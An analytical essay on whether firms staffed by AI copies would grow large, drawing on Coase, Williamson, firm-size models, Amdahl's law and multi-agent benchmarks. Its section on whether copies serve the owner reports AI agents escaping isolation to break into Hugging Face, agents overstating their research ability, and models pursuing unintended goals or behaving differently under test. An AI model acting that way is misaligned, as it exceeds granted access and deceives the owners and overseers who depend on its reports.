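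OpenAI's figures also give a rough hourly cost for running an agent. If half of the researchers use at least $600 a day and a tenth use at least $7,000, the average must be at least $940. OpenAI says its research organisation uses 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work, or about 25 hours, for every day of human work. Agents therefore cost at least $38 an hour at list price. That is comparable to a decent human wage, though an hour of an agent's work may differ in value from an hour of an engineer's.

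OpenAI pays for all this on top of the salaries of its researchers, who assign the work, often to several agents at once, and judge the results. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June the heaviest 1% of the company's users regularly got more than 60 hours of agent work done in a day by running agents in parallel. An all-AI firm would need another AI to assign and judge the work, and nobody has published what that would cost.

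### How close today's agents come to top people

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An intern works well below the level of a top expert like Jeff Dean, and the system doesn't always reach even an intern's level without help. Over six months in 2026, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning still made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

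An all-AI firm would have no people to make those interventions, so its success rate would be lower. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of such tasks, but half of the successes involved a person's help. If all of those would have failed without help, the success rate falls to 30% and the cost per success doubles. Some would probably have succeeded anyway, so doubling is a pessimistic estimate. But OpenAI also used an AI to judge which tasks had succeeded, and it may have counted some failures as successes.

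In October, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI answered the question of whether AI can automate AI research yet with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". If they are right, a firm can't rely on its AI researchers' own accounts to judge how good they are.

METR's time horizons look more impressive. Ord gives two hours for Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025. By May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is as far as its tasks can measure reliably. But a firm can rarely use a worker who fails half the time. Ord has suggested a simple rule for what happens at higher standards. If an agent is equally likely to go wrong in each minute of a task (as a person would time it), its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is

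success rate = 0.5^(*t* / *h*)

where *h* is its 50% time horizon. The length of task it completes 80% of the time is then about a third of *h*, and for 99% it is about a seventieth. A model with a horizon of 16 hours could do five-hour tasks at 80% reliability, but only 14-minute tasks at 99%.

The rule may be too harsh. Ord says Gus Hamilton has shown fairly convincingly that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, perhaps because an agent that gets through the first hour has interpreted the task correctly. Hamilton's estimates of the 99% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 99% of the time, differ from METR's by a factor of 20, so the true figure for today's agents is very uncertain.

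Even a perfect score on METR's tasks wouldn't show that a model matches top experts, because METR compares models with competent professionals on tasks with a clear end point. Jeff Dean's reputation rests on years of deciding what was worth building, a skill no benchmark measures.

### Why average workers don't add up to a star

If expert-level AI stays expensive, a firm might want to run many ordinary copies instead. A commenter on *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* imagines a choice between AIs that are better than any person but cost ten times as much as a person, and AIs with ordinary human skill that cost a hundredth as much as a person. For the price of one better AI, the firm could have a thousand ordinary ones.

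The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) that the thousand may be worth less because quantity is a poor substitute for quality in some work. Many people would rather hear one great singer than several mediocre ones in a row, and a patient who needs a difficult operation would pay far more than 10% extra for a surgeon who saves 10% more lives. Rosen adds that technology can let one person serve an enormous market. A singer puts in the same effort to make a recording whether a thousand or ten million people buy it, so a slightly better singer can take most of the sales and earn many times as much as the runner-up.

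Patel's AI engineers fit Rosen's theory well, except in what each copy costs. If a firm can copy the best engineer, it has little reason to copy the tenth best, and a small lead in quality could decide which model everybody runs. But pressing another record costs almost nothing, while each copy of an AI engineer needs its own compute. If the best engineer costs a thousand times as much to run as an ordinary one, the firm will use it only where the difference in quality is worth the money.

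A crowd of ordinary workers can sometimes produce a star's result by luck. If the quality of each attempt varies randomly along a bell curve, the best of a thousand attempts is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is 4.9 above. Copies do worse because they resemble one another. If 80% of the variation in quality on a given problem is common to all the copies, the best of a million is on average only about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean.

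The firm also has to recognise the best attempt. In mathematics, a computer can check a formal proof cheaply, so it can make sense to have a million copies attempt a proof and keep the one that works. A business strategy may take years to test, and by then the firm can't go back and try the alternatives. For such work, the firm needs a worker that is likely to be right the first time, and that worker may need a great deal of compute. Patel's example of a job worth $100 billion a year in inference is this kind of work.

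## Why firms stop growing, and whether AI staff would remove the cause

A firm that can afford expert copies may still get less from each one as it adds more, as human companies seem to with their staff. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1933 that the chance of a monopoly gives owners "a powerful incentive to continuous and unlimited expansion", a line that Hadfield and Koh quote. Yet no company has grown to employ everyone, so something must make growth expensive.

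Ronald Coase gave the classic explanation of why firms stop growing in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). He argued that companies exist because using a market costs money. A buyer has to find out prices, negotiate a contract and make sure the other side keeps to it. An employer avoids much of this by telling employees what to do. But managing employees has its own costs, which rise as managers have more to keep track of. A firm therefore expands until organising one more job inside costs as much as buying it outside.

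Suppose a company needs contracts reviewed, and a lawyer is paid the same for the work whether she is an employee or an outsider. Finding, briefing and checking an outside lawyer adds $200 per contract, while managing an in-house one adds $150, so the company employs a lawyer. If the company grows until managing her adds $250 per contract, using an outside lawyer becomes cheaper.

Patel applies Coase's theory in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He writes that five hundred years ago there were few big firms because nobody could coordinate knowledge work across thousands of people. Today a company can set up a chat channel or a staff database of any size. AI copies that exchange internal states would communicate even more easily, so he concludes that firms will probably become much larger.

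He counts only the costs inside the firm. Suppose AI cuts the cost of managing the in-house lawyer from $150 to $15. The company still keeps the reviews in-house if the cost of dealing with an outsider falls to $20, but buys them if that cost falls to $5. AI staff make firms larger only if they cut internal costs by more than they cut the cost of contracting.

### What gets lost between layers of management

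In 1967, Oliver Williamson modelled how firms lose control as they add layers of management. *The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) explains that in his model each layer passes on only a fraction β of the control exercised by the layer above, so after *n* handoffs only βⁿ of the original control is left. Some is lost because people misunderstand instructions, and some because they bend them to suit themselves.

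In an invented example, every manager oversees ten people, and each handoff loses a tenth of what the boss wanted. An employee who understood the boss perfectly would produce $100,000 a year, and one who gets 80% of the message produces $80,000. Each employee costs $65,000, including a share of the managers' pay.

| Handoffs | Employees at the bottom | What arrives | Profit per employee | Total profit |
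|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | $25,000 | $0.25 million |
| 2 | 100 | 81% | $16,000 | $1.6 million |
| 3 | 1,000 | 73% | $7,900 | $7.9 million |
| 4 | 10,000 | 66% | $610 | $6.1 million |
| 5 | 100,000 | 59% | −$5,951 | −$595 million |

The owner makes the most money with 1,000 employees. At 10,000 the firm makes a smaller profit, and at 100,000 it loses money on every employee.

Small improvements in β change this result a lot. If each handoff lost 1% of the message instead of 10%, 92% would survive eight handoffs, enough to reach 100 million employees. Giving each manager more people to oversee also helps. With 100 people per manager, a firm of 10,000 needs two handoffs instead of four, so 81% of the message arrives instead of 66%.

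Even in a company that still employs people, AI could plausibly reduce distortion in reporting and let each manager oversee more people. Klein and Wieczorek mention automatic reporting, which distorts information less than a chain of managers does, and automatic supervision of routine work. They also describe a 1978 refinement of Williamson's model by Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz, who argued that much depends on how managers supervise. Employees who can't predict when somebody will check their work can't save their effort for the checks, and software can check at random far more often than a manager can.

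### A formula for the best size of a firm

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, put people and AIs into one model of firm size. All three work at Google DeepMind, and Koh is also Hadfield's co-author. They separate two kinds of ability. Competence is how well a worker does tasks such as coding or writing. Coordination is how well a worker works with others, which includes communicating clearly and pursuing the same goal as everyone else. In their worked example, a firm with *m* workers has

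output per worker = *L* × e^(φ*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^*y* × 1/(1 + *m*)

*L* is the firm's competence, and it multiplies everything else. The second factor is the gain from dividing up the work, and its strength depends on φ, which is set at 1.75. This factor rises quickly at first, from 2.4 with one worker to 4.5 with six, but never goes above 5.75. The third factor is the gain from workers building on their colleagues' work, and *y* is the workforce's average coordination ability. The last factor shrinks as the firm grows, because each worker has to spread the same attention over more colleagues.

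The last two factors multiply to (1 + *m*)^(*y* − 1), which falls as the firm grows whenever *y* is below 1. Output per worker therefore rises at first, while dividing the work still brings large gains, and falls later. To find the peak, take the logarithm of the formula and differentiate it with respect to *m*. This gives φ/(1 + *m*)² − (1 − *y*)/(1 + *m*), which is zero when 1 + *m* = φ/(1 − *y*). So the best size is

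*m** = φ/(1 − *y*) − 1

Competence doesn't appear in this formula, so a workforce that becomes twice as good at its tasks produces twice as much at every size, but its best size stays the same. Better coordination changes the best size, and does so faster and faster as *y* approaches 1. The table shows this for a competence of 1.

| Average coordination *y* | Best size | Output per worker at the best size | Output per worker with 200,000 workers |
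|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.76 | 0.27 |
| 0.97 | about 57 | 4.94 | 3.99 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.41 | 5.09 |
| 1.01 | none | | 6.50 |

Imas and colleagues illustrate the formula with a small economy of coders, writers and coordinators. A coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, a writer scores the reverse, and both have a coordination ability of 0.75. Because the product needs both skills, weakness in either lowers a firm's competence, which is only 1.8 if the firm employs only coders. Coders produce 5.0 each in a firm of six, compared with 3.6 each alone. Twelve coders produce more as two firms of six than as one firm of twelve. In a firm with equal numbers of coders and writers, competence rises to 5 and output to 13.8 each, but the best size is still six.

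A coordinator scores only 1 for coding and 1 for writing, which makes her the worst worker in the economy on any test of individual skill, but her coordination ability is 0.97. When she joins three coders and three writers, the firm's total output rises from about 83 to 91, and its best size rises from six workers to seven.

Imas and colleagues find that when an AI has the average human's competence and coordination, the best all-AI firm has about seven copies. If the AI is better than every human at both tasks but coordinates no better than before, the firm produces far more, but its best size is still about seven. This is the most important result for Patel's argument, because it shows that his assumption that AIs can do anything a person can isn't enough to support his claim about size. A firm whose AIs coordinate only as well as people would stop growing at about the same size as a human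 firm, so his claim needs copies that coordinate better than any human workforce.

But all-AI firms don't have to be large to outcompete human ones. In one of the paper's scenarios, the AI has a competence of 4, compared with 5 for a balanced human team, and its coordination slowly improves. When coordination reaches about 0.85, all-AI firms become cheaper than human ones, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once. At that point, the best size for an all-AI firm is only about eleven copies. An economy could in principle consist of millions of firms this small.

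### What happens when coordination passes 1

When *y* is exactly 1, output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows, towards a ceiling of 5.75 times competence. When *y* is above 1, there is no ceiling. A larger firm always gets more out of each worker than a smaller one, so nothing inside the firm limits its growth, which depends on how much it can sell. Imas and colleagues call such AI "supercooperative".

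A worker could gain more from extra colleagues than it loses by dealing with them. The best reason to expect this is that a firm can use the same idea many times. If one copy finds a way to save every copy a minute a day, the idea is worth ten times as much to a firm with ten times as many copies. The larger firm also has ten times as many copies looking for such ideas, though copies of one model will often find the same ones.

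Crossing the threshold changes output per copy only slightly. If *y* is 1.01, a firm that grows from 174 copies to 200,000 gets 8% more out of each copy, and if *y* is 0.99, it gets 6% less. In a fiercely competitive market, a 6% disadvantage could still put the firm out of business, but other savings could easily make up for it.

Training is one example. In the model, every firm pays a fixed rent per copy and has no other AI costs. Suppose a firm instead trained its own AI, at the costs assumed earlier of $1 billion for training and $50,000 a year to run each copy. In the first year, each copy would cost about $5.8 million if the firm ran 174 of them, but $55,000 if it ran 200,000. No firm would stay at 174 copies to avoid the 6% loss of output per copy that comes with growing. But firms that rent AI share its training cost with other customers, so this pressure to grow would apply mainly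 to companies that train their own.

### How much the model leaves out

Imas and colleagues assume that firms can rent any number of copies at a fixed price. This is nearly true for a small firm, but a very large one raises the price of compute by buying it. In the earlier example, a firm that added 10% to world demand for compute raised the price by about 20%. If *y* is 1.01, growing tenfold raises output per copy by only 2.3%, so a firm that had to pay 20% more for compute would be worse off if it grew. If *y* is 1.1, output per copy rises by 26%, and the firm would still gain slightly from growing.

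The numbers shouldn't be taken as predictions. Imas and colleagues call their formula a little "ad hoc", and they chose its values to make the example easy to follow. The formula gives human firms a best size of six or seven, while Google has 200,000 employees. For 200,000 to be the best size, *y* would have to be 0.99999. One reason is probably that the model has no hierarchy. Real companies divide people into teams and have managers coordinate between them, so each employee doesn't have to coordinate with all the others.

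If large human firms are that close to the threshold, a tiny improvement could push them over it without warning. Imas and colleagues similarly suggest that an improvement too small for any benchmark to detect might reorganise the whole economy. Alternatively, the formula may be wrong for large firms.

The model has only one type of AI, so an all-AI firm can't balance its strengths and weaknesses as coders and writers do. A real firm could train separate specialists, but it would lose some of the savings from running identical copies. The model also treats competence and coordination as separate abilities, but an engineer who writes clear code is easier to work with, so progress on ordinary tasks might also raise *y*.

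Imas and colleagues put today's AI teams well below 1, citing experiments in which output grows more slowly than the number of agents. They infer that AI should make firms smaller and leaner for now, and point to Kim and Koning's finding that start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than others founded at the same time. But these counts leave out the agents. A start-up with 30 people and 300 agents may well be larger than one with 40 people, and Imas and colleagues want statisticians to count both people and agents.

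They also stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts. They expect regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to keep any single firm from growing indefinitely.

### When it gets cheaper to buy from others

The firms in this model don't hire one another, so it leaves out half of Coase's comparison. Klein and Wieczorek concentrate on that half and reach nearly the opposite conclusion for part of the economy. They think AI will make outside specialists so easy to use that many large companies will break up.

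Klein and Wieczorek's argument starts with the number of connections between suppliers. If every pair needs its own arrangement for exchanging data, ten suppliers need 45 arrangements and 100 need 4,950. If they all follow one technical standard, each connects only once, so 100 suppliers need 100 connections. Earlier attempts to build company software from separate services often failed because the arrangements for exchanging data kept breaking. Klein and Wieczorek believe language models can repair these automatically, since a model can usually work out that one system's "client" is another's "customer".

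They call the result a headless firm and compare its shape to an hourglass. At the top, customers say what they want through a single interface. In the middle, a thin layer of software turns each request into tasks, sends them out and checks the results. At the bottom, specialised agents from many suppliers compete for the tasks. The company in the middle needs few workers of its own.

Whether this works depends on the cost of checking. For a job that involves *k* suppliers, they write the cost as

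*b* × *k*^γ + *d* × *q* × *k*²

where *b* and *d* are cost rates. The first part covers checks on each supplier's work alone. It grows slowly if the same tests serve for many jobs, which makes γ less than 1. The second part covers results that have to agree with one another, and *q* is the share of suppliers whose results do. Set *b* and *d* to 1 and γ to 0.5. If nothing has to agree, going from four suppliers to 16 raises the cost of checking from 2 to 4. If a quarter of the results have to agree, the same change raises it from 6 to 68. Klein and Wieczorek accept that their hourglass would fail for jobs like keeping a bank's central ledger, where everything has to match.

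They also accept that AI makes large firms easier to manage, for Williamson's reasons, but they think the outcome depends on how quickly knowledge in a field goes out of date. They expect firms to grow in logistics, manufacturing and routine transaction processing, where methods change slowly. They expect firms to shrink in medicine, law and software, where methods change fast, because specialists can spread the cost of keeping up over many clients. A specialist in legal research, for example, can spread it over hundreds, while a company that does its own legal research pays for all of it.

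This argument is less convincing for an all-AI firm than for a human one, because an all-AI firm can spread the cost of keeping knowledge current across its copies. If 100,000 copies use the same legal knowledge, the firm has little reason to buy it from a specialist, though it might well buy a skill that only five copies need. A very large firm would then be the least likely to split into smaller ones.

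Klein and Wieczorek also rely on customers being able to replace a poor supplier instantly. But elsewhere in the paper they expect a specialist's agents to learn from a client's emails, documents and past negotiations until competitors can't match them. A client that replaced such a supplier would lose the benefit of that learning. Williamson called this problem a "hold-up", in which one side of a deal has invested so much in the relationship that the other can raise its price. Companies often avoid hold-ups by doing the work themselves.

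Nobody has tested the theory. Klein and Wieczorek offer only anecdotes about how easily developers can now connect new tools, and they have a stake in the answer because they founded Mantix, which builds software for this market. They still expect a few enormous companies to run the middle of the hourglass, each perhaps directing millions of outside agents. Such a company would have a small workforce of its own but would control as much work as the huge firm Patel imagines.

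### Decisions that management can't hand off

A different limit comes from the decisions that reach a manager's desk. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models human managers whose AI tools take over the routine part of supervision. Each subordinate uses up a fraction *c* of the manager's time, so the manager can oversee at most 1/*c* people. In the paper's numerical example,

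*c* = *f* + (0.3 − *f*) / (1 + *K*)

where *K* is the amount of AI help. Without any, *c* is 0.3 and a manager can oversee three people. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, had no *f*, so more AI always meant larger teams. With *K* at 10 a manager could oversee 37 people, and with *K* at 100, 337.

In September Farach, who works at Microsoft, added *f*, the minimum share of a manager's time that each subordinate takes up. This time goes to important decisions whose alternatives nobody can cheaply try out first. For instance, an AI tool can draft a newsroom's routine stories, but an editor still has to decide whether to run one that might bring a lawsuit. If *f* is 6%, a manager can oversee 12 people when *K* is 10, and never more than 1/0.06, or about 17, however good the tools become.

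This limits each manager but not the firm, because the firm can appoint more managers, as Farach says. By the paper's formula, a firm with 200,000 workers and a floor of 0.06 would need nearly 13,000 managers. In an all-AI firm where a manager costs as much to run as a worker, that adds only about 6% to the cost of the workforce.

The extra layers are a larger problem. With 17 subordinates per manager, 200,000 workers need five layers of managers. With 1,000 subordinates per manager, they would need two. If each layer lost a tenth of the message, as in the earlier example, 59% would get through five layers and 81% would get through two.

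It isn't clear that AI managers would have such a floor. Farach assumes people have one but hasn't measured it, and says applying the idea to AI agents would require a separate test. An all-AI firm could avoid some of these decisions. If a team can't choose between two designs for a program, the firm can start another team and build both. But it can't both settle a lawsuit and fight it, or both buy a competitor and leave it alone.

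Some evidence on how well AIs make such choices comes from a benchmark by Pan and colleagues, which Farach cites. It is built from points in software and research projects where an agent had to choose between two directions. Models chose correctly 62% of the time when the deciding evidence had already turned up, but only 21% when it would take a lot more work to appear. In a comparison of two models, letting them think longer made little difference. Extra training raised one model's accuracy on engineering choices by 18 percentage points, and advice from earlier attempts at the same tasks raised an agent's success rate from 15% to 34%. So AIs may be poor at this kind of judgment but able to improve, and a firm that records everything its agents try would have plenty of earlier attempts to learn from.

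Imas and colleagues point out another advantage that copies have over human managers. One copy can hand another its entire working state, where a person would have to write a summary. But the recipient still has to read it. A manager who wanted to know everything that ten subordinates know, each with 128,000 tokens of context, would have to read 1.28 million tokens, and the manager's own boss would have to read ten times as many. Long contexts are expensive to run, as described earlier, so managers in a large all-AI firm would probably rely on summaries too. They would lose some information at each handoff, though less than people do.

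### Whether copies have the owner's interests at heart

Cooperation is part of what Williamson's firm loses between layers. Employees want promotions, an easier day or a bigger department, so the company has to pay people to watch them. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel expects a workforce of copies to remove this principal-agent problem.

There is a good case that AI staff would remove this cause. Copies have the same weights, so they have the same inclinations. They also have no careers to protect, unlike a manager who approved a bad project and may hide the results until after the next promotion round. Hadfield and Koh note that most people dislike work, whereas developers can try to reward AI agents in a way that prevents shirking. If they succeed, nobody has to monitor effort.

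Still, two copies with the same weights can work against each other if they have different assignments. Hadfield and Koh write that developers currently tend to train agents for narrow goals, such as the number of customers served. If a firm tells one copy to close as many complaints as possible and another to keep refunds low, the first will tend to grant refunds and the second will tend to refuse them.

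A firm could instead reward all its copies for the firm's profit. But in a firm of 100,000 copies, one copy's work has almost no visible effect on profit, so the reward would be a poor measure of whether that copy had done well. Profit-sharing schemes in human companies have the same problem.

Hadfield and Koh's main objection is that even if all the copies pursue the same goal, it may not be the owner's. They compare training an AI to writing an employment contract. Neither a contract nor a reward can cover every situation, so the AI may learn to pursue something its designers didn't intend. As they put it, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it then also advised a user with marital troubles to consider hiring an assassin, which nobody had trained it to do.

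Staffing a firm with copies of one AI makes cheating an all-or-nothing risk for the owner. Suppose 1% of people would cheat their employer. A human firm of 10,000 then has about 100 cheats, who mostly act alone and whose honest colleagues may report them. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that a fault in an AI's training makes it cheat. A firm with 10,000 copies of that AI has a 99% chance of having no cheats and a 1% chance of having 10,000. The expected number of cheats is 100 in both firms, but the human firm will survive that many, while the all-AI firm may not survive 10,000.

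The copies' ability to work together would make this worse. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they cooperated on a scale that few human groups could manage in a few days, even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to Imas and colleagues, they exchanged 70,000 messages on their improvised board and shared a false belief about how their test would be graded. The agents didn't have much of a principal-agent problem among themselves, which made the one between them and OpenAI far more serious.

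Patel concedes part of this with his exception for shareholders. He calls it "the biggie" but doesn't say how it would affect the size of firms.

Shareholders would need new ways to protect themselves. They usually pay a chief executive partly in shares, so that she gets rich only if they do, but an AI has no obvious use for money. They can dismiss her, but replacing an AI with another copy of itself changes nothing. They can hire auditors, but an AI auditor built on the same model as the staff will tend to miss the same things, and a human auditor could read only a small fraction of what 100,000 copies write in a day.

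Shareholders would also have some powers over an AI executive that they lack over a human one. They could search the logs of everything it had read and written. They could also test it in thousands of simulated crises before giving it the job, since, as Hadfield and Koh point out, experiments on AI agents are cheap to run at scale. These tests would help only if the AI behaved in them as it would at work.

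Until owners can trust these checks, they have a reason to keep their firms smaller than the formula for the best size suggests. An investor with $10 billion might prefer ten firms running on different models to a single firm that gets slightly more out of each copy, because one badly trained model could then ruin only a tenth of the investment.

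## How groups of AI agents perform as more are added

Adding more copies doesn't always finish a job sooner, even if they cooperate perfectly. Suppose a software project would take one copy 100 days. Three days go on the design, which has to come first, and two on testing the finished program, which has to come last. The other 95 days of work consist of separate pieces that any number of copies can share. With 95 copies, that work takes one day and the whole project takes six, while a million copies would still need just over five days.

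The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument about processors in 1967. If a share *s* of a job has to happen in sequence, and *n* copies divide the rest evenly, then by Amdahl's law

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

As *n* grows, the term (1 − *s*)/*n* shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/*s*. If 5% of the job is sequential, that limit is 1/0.05, or 20, however many copies the firm runs.

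| Copies | 1% sequential | 5% sequential | 20% sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 times faster | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 19.6 | 5.0 |
| 1 million | 100 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

An all-AI firm suffers less from this than a human one. A person waiting for a colleague still draws a salary, but a waiting copy uses almost no compute, and the firm can use its chips for another job. The law also applies to one job at a time. A firm with a thousand unrelated projects can run them all at once, as Patel imagines, and complete a thousand times as many in a year as it would one at a time, though none finishes sooner. The firm needs faster copies to shorten the sequential steps, and even those won't make a cell culture grow faster or a court rule sooner.

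Amdahl's law also leaves out the time copies spend coordinating with one another. Suppose each copy on the 100-day project adds 14 minutes of merging and checking that delay the whole project. The speed-up is then 14.4 with 100 copies but only 6.7 with 1,000, slightly worse than with ten. Fred Brooks described a similar effect among human programmers in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), warning that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) applies his idea to AI agents. It reports that earlier researchers attributed the limits on large groups of agents partly to the growing work of coordination and partly to agents producing much the same work as one another.

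### Why teams of agents fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues examined records of 1,642 runs by teams of agents built with seven popular software frameworks, and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) links each group to a place where somebody could have caught the error: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the final check on their joint work.

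Imas and colleagues report from the same research that the teams failed at between 41% and 87% of their tasks. That range is hard to interpret without knowing how often a single agent would have failed at them. More important for an all-AI firm, the researchers expect that better models alone won't fix these failures. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their explanation that "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" when their structure is flawed.

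*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and team design, using the same tools, prompts and compute throughout. The agents in a team either worked independently, took direction from a coordinator, communicated directly with one another, or used a mix of these arrangements.

Adding agents lowered performance by 39–70% on planning tasks whose steps depend on one another, according to Imas and colleagues. Amdahl's law implies only that extra workers don't help with sequential work, but here they made the results worse, presumably because information could be lost at each handoff. Errors also spread more easily in teams without a central check on the work. In the worst case, uncoordinated agents amplified early mistakes by a factor of 17.2.

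Teamwork helped less when a single agent was already good at the task. If this also holds for much more capable models, a firm with expert-level copies would gain little from putting ten of them on a problem that one copy can handle, and would do better to give each copy its own problem.

Both studies date from 2025 and used models that are now well out of date. Their findings about structure may still hold, but their failure rates are a poor guide to what a team could do in late 2026.

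### One agent or several, on the same budget

Teams of agents often look better than they are because they use more tokens than a single agent. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tried to remove this advantage by giving one agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens. Each question required finding several facts in order, such as an author's birthplace, the country it now belongs to, and that country's first president.

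In the relay, a planner split the question into steps and a different agent took each one. In another team, agents worked on separate subtasks at the same time. In a third, agents had assigned roles, including a sceptic who looked for pitfalls. In the debate, two agents answered and then criticised each other. The last team produced several independent answers, and a judge picked one. The table gives the average accuracy over two sets of questions and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

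| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Relay | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Judge picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela give little weight to the results at 100 tokens, which is too few for any useful reasoning. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent beat every team on average. At 10,000 tokens, three of the teams almost matched it, but they used more of their allowance.

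Teams did best with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models. On the harder set of questions, with a limit of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%. But single Gemini agents tended to stop well short of the limit. When Tran and Kiela asked the single agent to consider several interpretations of the question before answering, its score rose to 45.5%. Most of debate's lead therefore seems to have come from thinking more, which makes the result weaker evidence against the idea that better models benefit less from teamwork.

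With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent and the relay both correctly answered the same 265 of 1,175 hard questions. The single agent alone got another 124 right, and the relay alone got 72. The relay considered about twice as many people, places and things, which sometimes led it to the right answer and sometimes to a wrong one. A firm that ran both and always chose the right answer when only one had it would have scored 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent. Making that choice is hard, especially when the checker is another copy that misses the same things.

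### Why splitting a problem loses information

Tran and Kiela also give a mathematical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the single agent has in its context, and *M* the messages that team members write on the basis of *C*. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. A summary of a file can't contain more evidence about who committed a crime than the file does.

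The proof is that the single agent can imitate whatever the team does with its messages, by writing itself the same messages and answering from those alone. So the lowest error rate possible from *C* can't be higher than the lowest possible from *M*.

The inequality applies to models that make the best possible use of what they read, and real models don't. To test how much this matters, Tran and Kiela gave a Qwen3 model damaged text and 1,000 thinking tokens. When they replaced 30% of the text's tokens with random ones, the single agent was still ahead of the relay. When they replaced 70%, the relay was clearly better, apparently because working in steps helped it filter out the random tokens. Masking tokens instead had a similar effect. But the single agent stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences on the same topic, which is closer to what an office worker faces.

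*PACE* (2026) lists further cases where the argument doesn't apply, including tasks in which agents need separate contexts, use outside tools in parallel, or run programs in isolation from one another. These cases cover much of what a company does. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tasks that needed many tools appeared to make teamwork less efficient. The two findings are compatible if what matters is whether the tool calls depend on each other. For example, ten agents can search ten archives at once, but they can't usefully share a spreadsheet in which every entry changes the next.

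The inequality also assumes that one agent could hold all of *C*. No context window is large enough for all of a company's information, so a firm the size of Google would have to divide its information among agents even if some were lost.

### More agents or longer thought

A firm with spare compute can put more agents on a problem or let one agent reason for longer. Toby Ord compares the two in *Swarm scaling* (2026). According to Imas and colleagues, he finds that adding agents gives roughly half the gain of longer reasoning by one agent, and that the output of a team of *n* agents grows in proportion to *n* raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68.

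With those powers, doubling the number of agents multiplies output by 1.4 to 1.6, and ten times as many agents produce three to five times as much. If copies coordinated this badly, the formula for the best size of a firm would give two to five copies. Imas and colleagues add that the powers probably understate what a team is worth because they leave out the time saved when agents work in parallel, and a company may be willing to pay double for an answer on the same day.

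Ord's comparison might also change for very long jobs. In an online comment, he notes that the usual measurements stop before a single agent fills its context, which holds a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in July 2026. Beyond that point the agent has to compress its earlier thoughts, and Ord guesses that the gains from further thinking would then slow somewhat. Teams might then become competitive. But ten agents that had each produced 900,000 tokens of thought couldn't read one another's work in full either. They would have to exchange summaries, which may be no better than one agent reading summaries of its own work.

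Noam Brown of OpenAI is also cautious. OpenAI's researchers have run thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems. In a September 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, which Imas and colleagues cite, Brown credited coordination among agents with less than 10% of recent breakthroughs at the frontier and gave most of the credit to single agents that can work for a long time. He said it is hard to train agents to cooperate because they easily settle into working independently, which works tolerably well, and then have little reason to discover a better strategy.

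Brown's estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it carries some weight because his employer sells multi-agent tools. It reflects what coordination has contributed while developers are still learning how to train agents to coordinate. It isn't evidence against running many agents on separate problems, which needs no coordination.

### What teams of 2026 models can do

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, it compared the model's highest setting, which runs four agents in parallel by default, with a single agent on three benchmarks (*GPT‑5.6*, 2026). The score rose from 90.4% to 92.2% on BrowseComp, which tests web search; from 71.2% to 74.3% on SEC-Bench Pro, which involves demonstrating security flaws in complex software; and from 88.8% to 91.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work.

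These gains are small, though the single agent's scores left limited room for improvement. The team failed 11% to 28% fewer tasks than the single agent. OpenAI estimates that the team also reached a given score sooner, which may matter more to customers than a few extra points. The team used more tokens, so the test can't show whether one agent would have done as well with the same number of tokens. OpenAI's developer guide recommends such teams for complex tasks that can run in parallel, with a main agent that hands out the work and combines the results.

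Much larger groups can work too, if their designers organise them well. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had hundreds of agents rebuild the database program SQLite in the programming language Rust. The agents had the 835-page manual but no access to the original code, the test suite or the internet. Planner agents split the goal into smaller and smaller parts until worker agents could carry out each one. Cursor then graded the result on millions of database queries that the agents had never seen.

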